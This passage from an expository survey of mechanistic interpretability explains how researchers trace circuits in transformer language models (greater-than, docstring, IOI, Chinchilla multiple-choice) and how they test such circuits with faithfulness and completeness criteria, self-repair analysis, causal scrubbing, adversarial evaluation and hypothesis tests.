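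The table shows what each MLP does with the year. The last two columns show how much the score dropped when the researchers corrupted only that MLP's direct path to the logits, or only its paths through later MLPs.

| MLP | Endings its output favours | Drop, direct path | Drop, through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | The start year itself | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
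| 10 | Years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Roughly the first 50 years after it | Its only route | None |

MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, and patching most of them one at a time changed almost nothing. Let $a_n(s)$ be the activation of neuron $n$ when the start year is $s$, and let $w_n(y)$ be the amount that one unit of activation adds to the logit of ending $y$. Leaving out layer normalisation, the MLP adds

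$$\sum_n a_n(s)\, w_n(y)$$

to that logit. A different start year can only scale a neuron's fixed pattern $w_n$ up or down. It can't move the cutoff from 32 to 57, so no single neuron computes greater-than. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one.

It is still unclear how the neurons get the right activations. The vectors that enter the MLPs lie in order of start year when projected onto two dimensions, which looks like a number line the model could use, but deleting those dimensions barely affected performance. Erasing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

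#### How much the circuit recovers, and on which prompts

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues sent the real prompt only along the circuit's own edges and the 01 prompt along every other edge. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they swapped the two prompts, the score fell to −36.6%. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, but the two figures aren't comparable because the IOI test let every MLP run normally. In Hanna and colleagues' test, the MLPs inside the circuit received corrupted input from components outside it.

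The circuit also works on some other prompts. With the rest of the model ablated, it recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences about an event that "started" in one year and "ended" in another, and 88.9% on price ranges. On a bare list of increasing years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%.

Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model should choose an earlier year, but the greater-than circuit activates and the model chooses a later one. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would give a correct answer, the model uses other heads and MLPs and repeats "32". The circuit seems to respond more to a kind of text than to the relation "greater than". Hanna and colleagues place it between memorisation and general arithmetic, and note that the MLPs could be acting as a lookup table.

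### The docstring circuit

In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) chose their task by searching Python code for places where a four-layer attention-only model predicted much better than a three-layer one. The clearest case was the documentation at the top of a function. If the function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the documentation has already described "load" and "size", the model should predict "files" next. The four-layer model predicted the correct argument in about 75% of cases.

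The model can get this answer in at least two ways. It can find which argument followed "size" in the definition, or it can count the lines and take the third argument. The researchers found signs of both, so they added extra arguments that made counting give the wrong answer, and accuracy fell to 56%. The circuit they traced therefore covers only one of the ways the model handles ordinary documentation.

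They used three corrupted prompts, which changed the answer, the other arguments in the definition, or the arguments in the documentation. Together these revealed three steps:

1. In the definition, heads 1.4 and 2.0 pass "size" forward by way of the comma, so the position of "files" also records what came before it.
2. At the end of the prompt, head 1.4 acts as an induction head, attending to "size" in the documentation and copying it to the last position.
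3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 match the two copies of "size", attend to "files" and raise its logit.

Head 1.4 thus does two jobs in one prompt, depending largely on the token at the position it is writing to. Head 0.4 was also surprising, because it supplies information about position without using the position embeddings. It spreads its attention across all earlier tokens, so each token gets a smaller share as the text grows, and head 1.4 uses this to tell the latest line from the one before.

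With only eight heads left intact, the model chose the right argument 42% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Adding three more heads raised this to 58%, slightly above the full model's 56%. But removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%, so the full model is an awkward standard for judging the circuit.

### The same heads on a second task

If every task had its own circuit, a catalogue of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether IOI and a task called Colored Objects share circuit components. Each Colored Objects prompt gives a worked example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small does poorly at this task, so they used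 GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, and began by repeating the IOI study on it.

The IOI circuit reappeared in GPT-2 medium with one notable change. The model's only negative mover head, 19.1, attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of the wrong answer, unlike the negative movers in GPT-2 small. It contributes more to the logit difference than any other head.

On the Colored Objects task, duplicate token and induction heads first detect that the question repeats the word "pencil". "Content gatherer" heads then carry information from the question to the last position, and mover heads copy a colour from the list. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing randomly among three colours. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in those layers had no effect.

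Of the 32 heads that belong to either circuit, 25 (78%) belong to both. The other seven are three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover, which are only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers, which are only in the Colored Objects circuit. To check that such overlap isn't automatic, Merullo and colleagues traced two more tasks in the same model. Greater-than shared 3 of its 18 components with IOI and 4 with Colored Objects. A task about capital cities shared 4 of its 16 components with both, all of them mover heads. Any overlap figure depends on what the researcher counts as part of each circuit, and Merullo and colleagues used the top 2% of heads at each stage of patching.

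#### Repairing the model's mistakes

GPT-2 medium always outputs one of the three colours on the list, but it is right only about half the time. The three S-inhibition heads are active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of concentrating on the wrong ones. The negative mover head attends mostly to the first token of the text. The researchers forced these four heads to split their attention between the two wrong colours, as the IOI circuit would suggest. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

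The rise in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had to know the right answer to set the attention, and any head that lowers the logits of the wrong colours will help. Changing the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The mover heads give better evidence, because the researchers didn't change them directly. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The S-inhibition heads affect the name movers in the same way in IOI, so the link between the two groups seems to work on both tasks. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model can't use this link without the intervention because the content gatherers, in layers 11 to 13, finish too late to inform the S-inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13.

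Larger models seem to reuse fewer of the exact same heads across tasks. In a preliminary comparison, IOI and Colored Objects shared five of their ten most important output heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in XL, four of the top IOI heads also acted as movers on Colored Objects.

### Across model sizes and through training

Most circuit studies examine one finished model. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of the Pythia models, which were released with 154 checkpoints each. They studied IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement and gendered pronouns in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they used an automatic gradient-based method to search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

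Models of very different sizes learned each task after a similar amount of text. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, as the models learned IOI or just before. Larger models didn't always learn faster. The 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned IOI at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

Individual heads kept changing later in training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost its successor behaviour near the end of training, just as head 11.0 showed more of it. Self-repair might explain how the model's performance stayed steady through these changes, but Tigges and colleagues did not test that.

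They did test whether the IOI algorithm survived these changes. First they traced the circuit by hand in the finished Pythia-160M. For each of its three steps, they then computed

$$\frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads that should matter at this step}}{\text{effect of ablating all heads that could matter at this step}}$$

at many checkpoints and in larger models. The first step runs from the induction and duplicate token heads to the S-inhibition heads, the second from those to the name movers, and the third from the name movers and copy suppression heads to the logits. The ratios were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they stayed stable after the circuit had formed.

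This is good evidence that the same classes of heads continued to perform the task. It is weaker evidence about the details of how they did so, because the researchers selected the heads again at each checkpoint by testing them for the expected roles. For example, a change in how the heads encode the position of a name could leave the ratios unchanged.

Pythia-160M has no duplicate token heads in its IOI circuit, while the larger models do. The copy suppression heads in Pythia help with the task, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium, because they lower the logit of the repeated name. Larger models had larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

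All Pythia models share an architecture and a training set, so their agreement doesn't show that an unrelated model would learn the same solution. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Circuits that look different may still work the same way. In five Pythia models, Makou and colleagues found circuits with different edges that carried out the same computation.

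### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the method to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 heads and 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional subjects. A model must know the answer and match it to the right letter, and the researchers studied only the second skill, which smaller models lack. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26%, near chance, when it had to give the letter, but 32% when scored by the text of the answer. The 70-billion version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text.

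Patching over 5,000 components one by one takes a lot of compute, so Lieberum and colleagues started with direct logit attribution, which covers every component in one run. They scored each component by its contribution to the logit of the correct letter, minus its average contribution to the logits of A, B, C and D. Subtracting the average excludes components that only raise all four logits equally. 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers patched the activations of all 45 from one prompt into a run on a second prompt, the model gave the first prompt's answer with most of its usual accuracy.

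This is a denoising patch, so it doesn't show how the model found the answer. The two single components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers could not explain why.

The 32 heads fall into four loose groups by attention pattern. "Correct letter" heads attend from the last token to the letter of the right option. A second group attends to all four letters about equally, and a third attends mostly to one fixed letter. "Amplification" heads attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen information already there. Earlier heads, above all 24.18, read the text of the options, which none of the four groups does directly. They attend to the text of the right answer and pass information to the correct letter heads' queries. Lieberum and colleagues called these earlier heads content gatherers, a name that Merullo and colleagues later borrowed.

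#### What the correct letter heads look for

The researchers then asked what information the queries and keys of the correct letter heads contain. They split each query and key into its average over many prompts, $\bar q$ or $\bar k$, and a remainder that varies, $q_\delta$ or $k_\delta$. The attention score becomes

$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + q_\delta \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot k_\delta + q_\delta \cdot k_\delta$$

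The first two terms are the same for all four letters, so they can't favour any of them. In practice only the last term carried much information about which letter was right. Its vectors could be compressed to three dimensions with no loss of performance on the benchmark. Four evenly separated points need three dimensions, and in one head the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, with the queries for each answer pointing toward the matching corner.

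The heads seem to use both an item's position in a list and something specific to the letters A to D. If they used only position, they should work just as well with other labels. Changing the punctuation between the options made no significant difference, but replacing A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P did, and the three-dimensional version then recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads put almost no attention on the labels.

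Lieberum and colleagues described the heads' operation as a short program, but warned that variable names such as "item number" are only roughly accurate. They left most of the rest of the circuit untraced, including the MLPs that seem to prepare the labels. They did not study how the model works out which answer is correct.

### How far head-level tracing has gone

The table compares circuits in models of different sizes. Most of the circuit sizes come from the collection that Haklay and colleagues assembled for their AI agent.

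| Task | Model | Heads in the model | Heads in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 144 | 26 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 144 | 8, plus 4 MLPs |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 144 | 14 |
| Colored Objects | GPT-2 medium | 384 | 27 |
| Which object is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 1,024 | 64 |
| Multiple choice, final step only | Chinchilla 70B | 5,120 | 32, plus 13 MLPs |

The 64 heads in the LLaMA-7B circuit fall into only four classes, though many fit their class loosely. A larger circuit therefore doesn't necessarily implement a more complicated algorithm, but it has many more heads to check.

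In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for induction circuits in three newer open-weight models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, so about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time. Xu kept heads whose attention to the induction target was at least 50 times what evenly spread attention would give. Zeroing those heads did far more damage than zeroing the same number of random heads in the same layers. In every model tested, a circuit of three to six heads was necessary.

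However, the three models predicted the right token in only 1% to 5% of sequences on the synthetic test before any ablation. That is well above chance for random tokens but leaves little room for accuracy to fall. The evidence is stronger in a 51-million-parameter model that Xu trained to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. In one copy of the model, zeroing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while zeroing four other heads in that layer had no effect.

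Xu trained this small model six times from different random starting weights. All six copies learned the task, but each used different heads. A label such as "9.9 is a name mover" therefore describes one trained copy of GPT-2 small, and in another copy a different head might do that job. Algorithms may vary too. Xu summarises a companion study in which models from different families relied on different attention patterns for the same tasks, including IOI, so the consistency within Pythia may not extend to other families. Plain induction may be an exception, since Xu's own search found a small induction circuit in every model.

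## Testing whether the circuit accounts for the behaviour

Each study so far reported how much of the model's performance its circuit reproduces, such as 87% of the logit difference for IOI and about 89% of the score for greater-than. Wang and colleagues thought this was not enough, and proposed three criteria that later work has adopted in various forms. A circuit should be faithful, meaning it performs the task about as well as the whole model. It should be complete, meaning it contains everything the model uses for the task. It should also be minimal, with no parts that the task doesn't need.

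### The three criteria

Write $M$ for the full model and $C$ for the circuit. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced every node outside it with that node's mean over the three-name prompts. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference over IOI sentences when only the circuit runs normally, and $F(M)$ the average for the intact model. The circuit is faithful if this gap is small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

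A circuit can pass this test and still leave out much of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and solves the task if either one works (an OR gate). A researcher who has found only $C_1$ has a perfectly faithful circuit but doesn't know that $C_2$ exists.

Completeness catches this by removing the same parts from the circuit and from the model. For every set $K$ of nodes in the circuit, the "incompleteness score" should be small:

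$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Here $C \setminus K$ means the circuit without $K$. In the example, if $K$ is all of $C_1$, removing it leaves the researcher's circuit empty, so the circuit fails. The model still succeeds using $C_2$, so the score is large.

Minimality asks whether each node $v$ makes a difference, and it also needs a set $K$. If the researcher has found both $C_1$ and $C_2$, deleting one node from $C_1$ changes nothing, because $C_2$ still solves the task. But if $C_2$ is removed first, deleting any essential node of $C_1$ destroys the behaviour. A node therefore passes if there is some set $K$ of other nodes for which this score is large:

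$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Completeness has to hold for every subset $K$ of the circuit's nodes, while minimality needs only one suitable $K$ per node. This makes minimality fairly easy to pass and completeness almost impossible to establish. The IOI circuit's 26 nodes have about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only test a sample of them for failures.

### How the IOI circuit scored

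The intact model's logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 (13%) lower. To test completeness, Wang and colleagues chose $K$ by drawing ten sets at random, by taking each class of heads in turn, and by running a greedy search that added heads one at a time to make the score as large as possible. The random sets and the classes gave small scores, but the greedy search found sets with scores up to 3.09, nearly as large as the intact model's logit difference.

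With some heads removed, the circuit differs in behaviour from the model about as much as a model that solves the task differs from one with no preference between the names. One of the greedy sets contains name movers 9.6 and 9.9, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, and previous-token head 2.2. The other sets also mix classes of head, and Wang and colleagues could not work out from them what the circuit lacks. They acknowledge that the circuit fails the most challenging tests.

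Every node passed the minimality test, with a score of at least 1% of the model's logit difference, but the scores vary widely. Once the other two duplicate token heads have been removed, removing head 0.1 lowers the circuit's logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, a drop equal to 37% of the model's logit difference. Removing backup head 9.0 or 11.9 lowers the circuit's logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after most of the other heads that write to the output have been removed.

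The score is also an absolute value, so a head can pass even if it lowers the logit difference. With 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing name mover 9.6 raises the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Head 9.6 therefore has an effect in this test, but that effect is the opposite of its role in the intact model.

The clearest evidence that faithfulness is a weak test is a "naive" 13-head circuit that Wang and colleagues built without the backup name movers, the negative name movers and the three "fuzzy" heads. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so judging by faithfulness alone would favour the naive one. The missing negative name movers may be part of the reason. Removing both of them from the 26-head circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, above the full model's, so leaving out heads that oppose the answer can make up for leaving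 out heads that support it.

Completeness tests partly distinguish the two circuits. Removing the name movers leaves the naive circuit with no heads that copy names, while the full model still has its backup name movers and keeps 95% of its logit difference. Removing random sets of heads also shows that the naive circuit is incomplete. But the greedy search found similarly large failures in both circuits, so the extra 13 heads improved the result only on the easier tests.

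### Predicting the model's mistakes

Researchers can also test a circuit on prompts they did not use to find it. The IOI mechanism detects the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which the correct name is also repeated. They added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives something away. The model's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%.

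An extra sentence might confuse the model regardless of its content, so they also ran a control in which the added sentence was about John. The logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64, and the model preferred the wrong name in only 0.4% of cases. The errors were therefore caused by repeating the right name, as expected from the circuit.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. Someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which never happens in the prompts used for tracing, so the circuit doesn't explain how the model handles such sentences. The three-step procedure removes every repeated name, which would leave none here, yet the model still preferred the right name about three times out of four.

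### Self-repair

Completeness compares the circuit with the full model after removing the same components from both. Removing components from the model can change how the remaining ones behave. The backup name movers showed this for three heads on one task. In their Hydra effect study, McGrath and colleagues measured how general it is in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

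They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because the replacement also deprives later layers of information they might use. For most layers and prompts it was smaller, because later layers changed what they wrote. McGrath and colleagues added up these changes. If $\mathrm{DE}_l$ is the direct effect of a later attention or MLP layer $l$, the compensation for ablating layer $m$ is

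$$\sum_{l\ \text{after}\ m} \left(\mathrm{DE}_l^{\text{after ablation}} - \mathrm{DE}_l^{\text{before}}\right)$$

In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of it came from another attention layer contributing more. On one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 made up part of the loss when layer 18 was ablated, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLPs' contribution grew with the depth of the ablated layer, and accounted for almost all of the compensation when layer 23 of 32 was ablated.

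Replacing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, so Rushing and Nanda replaced single heads and used ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount varied too much from token to token to summarise with a typical percentage. On some tokens the rest of the model overcorrected, and the correct token's logit was higher without the head.

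#### What causes it

Some self-repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that supports the right answer usually points the same way as much of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The new scale $S'$ is smaller, and everything that remains counts for more:

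$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect, even though no other component has responded.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They also ablated one head of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where it mattered most. The scale shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% with mean ablation, and on all of them with zero ablation. Scoring by logit difference reduces the problem, because the first term then multiplies a logit gap of about 3 instead of a full logit value. This fits the TransformerLens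 notebook, where normalisation explained very little of the recovery after head 9.9 was deleted.

Another cause is the loss of a later component's counteracting effect. Suppose one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Deleting the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and the other $0.7x$ looks like repair. Head 10.7, which suppresses copying, works this way, and Rushing and Nanda found individual neurons that do too. In the last MLP of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons do this on different prompts, so researchers can't simply freeze a fixed list of them.

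The third explanation is more speculative. Under the "iterative inference" hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the final answer, and each layer corrects some of the remaining error. Several heads may be able to move a name, but each does so only if no earlier head already has. If the name movers are ablated, a later head moves the name instead.

In support, Rushing and Nanda fed the backup name movers the version of the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began to move names. The backups also move names on some ordinary text. However, informal observation suggests that previous-token and induction heads aren't repaired, and one later head can't easily redo work that takes a chain of several heads, like that of the S-inhibition heads.

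None of this explains why training would produce a capacity that the model never needs when it runs normally. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that tolerate such failures.

#### What it means for completeness

Self-repair makes it unclear what a complete circuit should contain. Wang and colleagues' criterion requires a circuit to account for what the model can do after any of its parts are removed, so the IOI circuit must include the backup name movers, which the model uses once the name movers are gone. Someone who wants to know only how the model produces the answer on an ordinary sentence has a much narrower question, and could reasonably leave most of the backups out.

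Rushing and Nanda think that tracing still works in most cases despite self-repair. Tracing only requires deciding whether a head belongs in the circuit, and a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so an ablation that understates their effects will still pick them out. It may miss heads near the cutoff and any whose ablation is completely repaired. To reduce the distortion, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation scale fixed, or patching paths instead of whole components.

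### The same circuit under other ablations

The 87% figure also depends on how the circuit is tested. Miller and colleagues kept the IOI circuit fixed and changed the test one choice at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the share of the logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| Ablate the edges outside the circuit, not the nodes | Much higher |
| Use each head's output on another prompt, not the mean | Lower (clear for nodes, not statistically significant for edges) |
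| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Lower |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |
| Average over more three-name prompts to get the mean | Rises steadily |
| Test on BABA sentences only, not ABBA only | Higher |

The test that best matches Wang and colleagues' claim ablates edges at the specified token positions. Under this test, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. A circuit that exceeds the full model's preference is also unfaithful.

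The order of averaging matters because the model's own logit difference varies between prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. Both methods are legitimate, but the second gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the model was nearly undecided.

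Scores varied widely from prompt to prompt under every version. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the calculation divides by the model's own logit difference, which was close to zero on those prompts. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that a circuit may score well because its overshoots and undershoots cancel. They want researchers to report the spread and the worst cases along with the mean.

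Other circuits were just as sensitive to how the ablation was done. When edges were ablated, the docstring circuit did much better with mean ablation than with resampling. It scored low when it was restricted to the token positions Heimersheim and Janiak specified, which suggests that some of the model's computation happens at other positions.

A circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays was tested using replacement activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. The circuit never gave the right answer, because the replacement activations supplied a wrong one. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers who found the circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this result doesn't refute their claim. A circuit can therefore get a very low faithfulness score because the test measures something its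 discoverers never claimed.

### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests whether the right parts are in the circuit but not whether the explanation of those parts is right, so a circuit could score 100% with every head mislabeled. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, tests both by making every replacement that the explanation implies should be harmless, all at once.

The researcher first writes the explanation as a small program and says which part of the model corresponds to which step. Suppose a network reads three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and part C is irrelevant. This allows two kinds of swap:

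- **Equivalent activations.** On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is greater than 3 both times. If A only checks that, its activation on one input can replace its activation on the other.
- **Irrelevant activations.** C can take its value from any input at all. So can the second and third numbers wherever they feed into A.

The algorithm applies these swaps from the output backward:

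1. Pick a random input as the reference.
2. For each part that feeds the output, draw a new random input. If the hypothesis gives the part a role, the new input must agree with the reference on whatever the part is supposed to compute. If the hypothesis calls the part irrelevant, any input will do.
3. Do the same for the parts that feed those parts, and so on back to the input.
4. Compute the output from this patchwork, repeat many times, and compare the average performance with the original model's.

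If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay the same. A drop means that the model uses information the hypothesis leaves out, or that some part doesn't compute what the hypothesis claims. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' path patching is a simpler version that tests only which routes matter, not what each part computes.

Redwood Research replaces a component's activation with one from another input, because replacing it with zero or its mean tests a different claim. A component is irrelevant if its activation carries no information the task needs. Later parts of the model may still rely on that activation having its usual size and variation, which an activation from a randomly chosen input preserves.

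#### Results on small models

One of the test cases was a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Redwood Research had already worked out by other means how the model does this, and believed that three heads carry the result. On a scale where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss with the labels shuffled, this explanation recovered 88% when it also specified how two of the heads get their information, and 84% when it specified this for the third head instead. With all of these claims included, it recovered 72%. A more detailed explanation permits more swaps and so has more chances to fail, which means scores are comparable only between explanations of similar detail. The claim that every part of the model matters would score 100% without explaining anything.

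The textbook account of induction recovered 35% in a two-layer attention-only model. The score rose to 86% after the researchers allowed the induction head to match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information from the current position into its query and value, and treated separately three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a similarly low score, 28.2%, for the textbook account.

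#### Results on IOI

One of the IOI study's co-authors later scrubbed the IOI circuit on 100 sentences. In the first run, the MLPs on every path worked normally, as in the original faithfulness test. The logit difference fell to 1.85, or 50% of the original, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. The second run kept only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit, and the logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 points. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model in the second run gives the wrong name a higher logit on about a third of sentences.

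The co-author gave two reasons why the result fell below 87%. Swapping in activations from other prompts does more damage here than mean ablation. Scrubbing also restricts paths, while the original test let the name movers read the induction heads' correct output directly, a connection the circuit doesn't include. The co-author thought the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths also mattered and nobody had a short description of them. The result lowered the co-author's confidence in the explanation, though not enough to abandon the paper's claims.

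#### Where scrubbing goes wrong

A wrong hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing if two features always occur together in the dataset, because scrubbing then can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. Scrubbing also overrates hypotheses that ignore opposing components, and Redwood Research gives the negative name movers as an example. Testing the claim that a part depends only on the name in a certain position requires other inputs with the same name there, and for longer patterns there may be none. Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this would change the score most, so that a hypothesis couldn't benefit from leaving something out.

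The scores are also hard to interpret. One of the method's authors wrote some months later that their biggest regret about the work was assuming they knew what the numbers meant.

### The worst prompts

A circuit can score well on average and still fail completely on some prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for such prompts in the IOI, greater-than and docstring tasks. They ablated every edge outside the circuit by substituting activations from a corrupted prompt, then used KL divergence to measure how far the output moved from the full model's. For each task, they tested all one million pairings of 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones.

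They did this with both matched and unmatched prompts. In the matched version, the corrupted prompt keeps the surrounding details of the clean one, so an IOI pair has the same place and object and differs only in the names. In the unmatched version, any corrupted prompt can go with any clean one. They argue that the unmatched version is fair because the published IOI mechanism doesn't depend on the place or the object.

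| Circuit | Mean, matched | Worst, matched | Mean, unmatched | Worst, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

A divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives the model's predicted tokens, in the geometric mean, a little over half the probability that the model gives them. A divergence of 5.15 means that it gives them less than 1% of the model's probability.

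In the worst unmatched IOI pair, the clean prompt is "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction is "them". Errors like this are only weak evidence against Wang and colleagues' account, since they claimed to explain just the choice between the two names.

The matched failures are more damaging. In all ten of the worst matched examples the paper lists, the circuit's top prediction is the repeated name, which is the mistake the mechanism is supposed to prevent. The full model gets all ten right.

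Many of the worst unmatched IOI prompts mention a kiss or a necklace, and results for these two objects were also especially poor across the whole sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The evidence is weak because the dataset has only eight objects and a basketball appears in four of the ten worst pairs. They have not looked for the components responsible.

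The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst unmatched cases, its top prediction was the same as the model's. As one would expect, its largest errors came when the clean year ended in a high number such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, and the corrupted year ended in 01, which allows almost any answer.

The worst case in a sample depends on how many prompts the researcher tries, while a high percentile is more stable. The paper calculates that about 1,050 independent pairs are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, using the sample's 99.5th percentile as the bound. This takes little compute for a small model, so a circuit study can easily report such a bound. It covers only the kind of prompt that the researcher sampled.

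### Formal hypothesis tests

Most of these tests give a number, and readers must decide how large is large enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns the requirements into statistical tests of whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether every part of the circuit is needed. A circuit fails when the data reject one of these requirements, so the result no longer depends on a researcher's judgement of whether a score is high enough.

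The paper applies its tests to six published circuits. The docstring circuit passed the test of minimality. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model. A circuit can therefore contain unnecessary edges and still miss parts of the mechanism. The minimality scores for the IOI heads would not show this, because Wang and colleagues removed whole heads rather than single edges.

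*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) offers a common theory for these methods. It treats an explanation as a simplified causal model of the network, and patching, circuit analysis and causal scrubbing as ways to check whether that model matches the network.

### What a partial circuit is worth

Defenders of partial circuits mostly accept the failures but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. Wang and colleagues compare their work to the study of model organisms in biology, where studying one species in detail reveals things that are also true of others. The IOI circuit has been useful in this way. Although it was incomplete, it revealed backup heads, heads that lower the correct answer's score, and heads that pass on a position instead of a word. Later studies found self-repair and copy suppression in other models.

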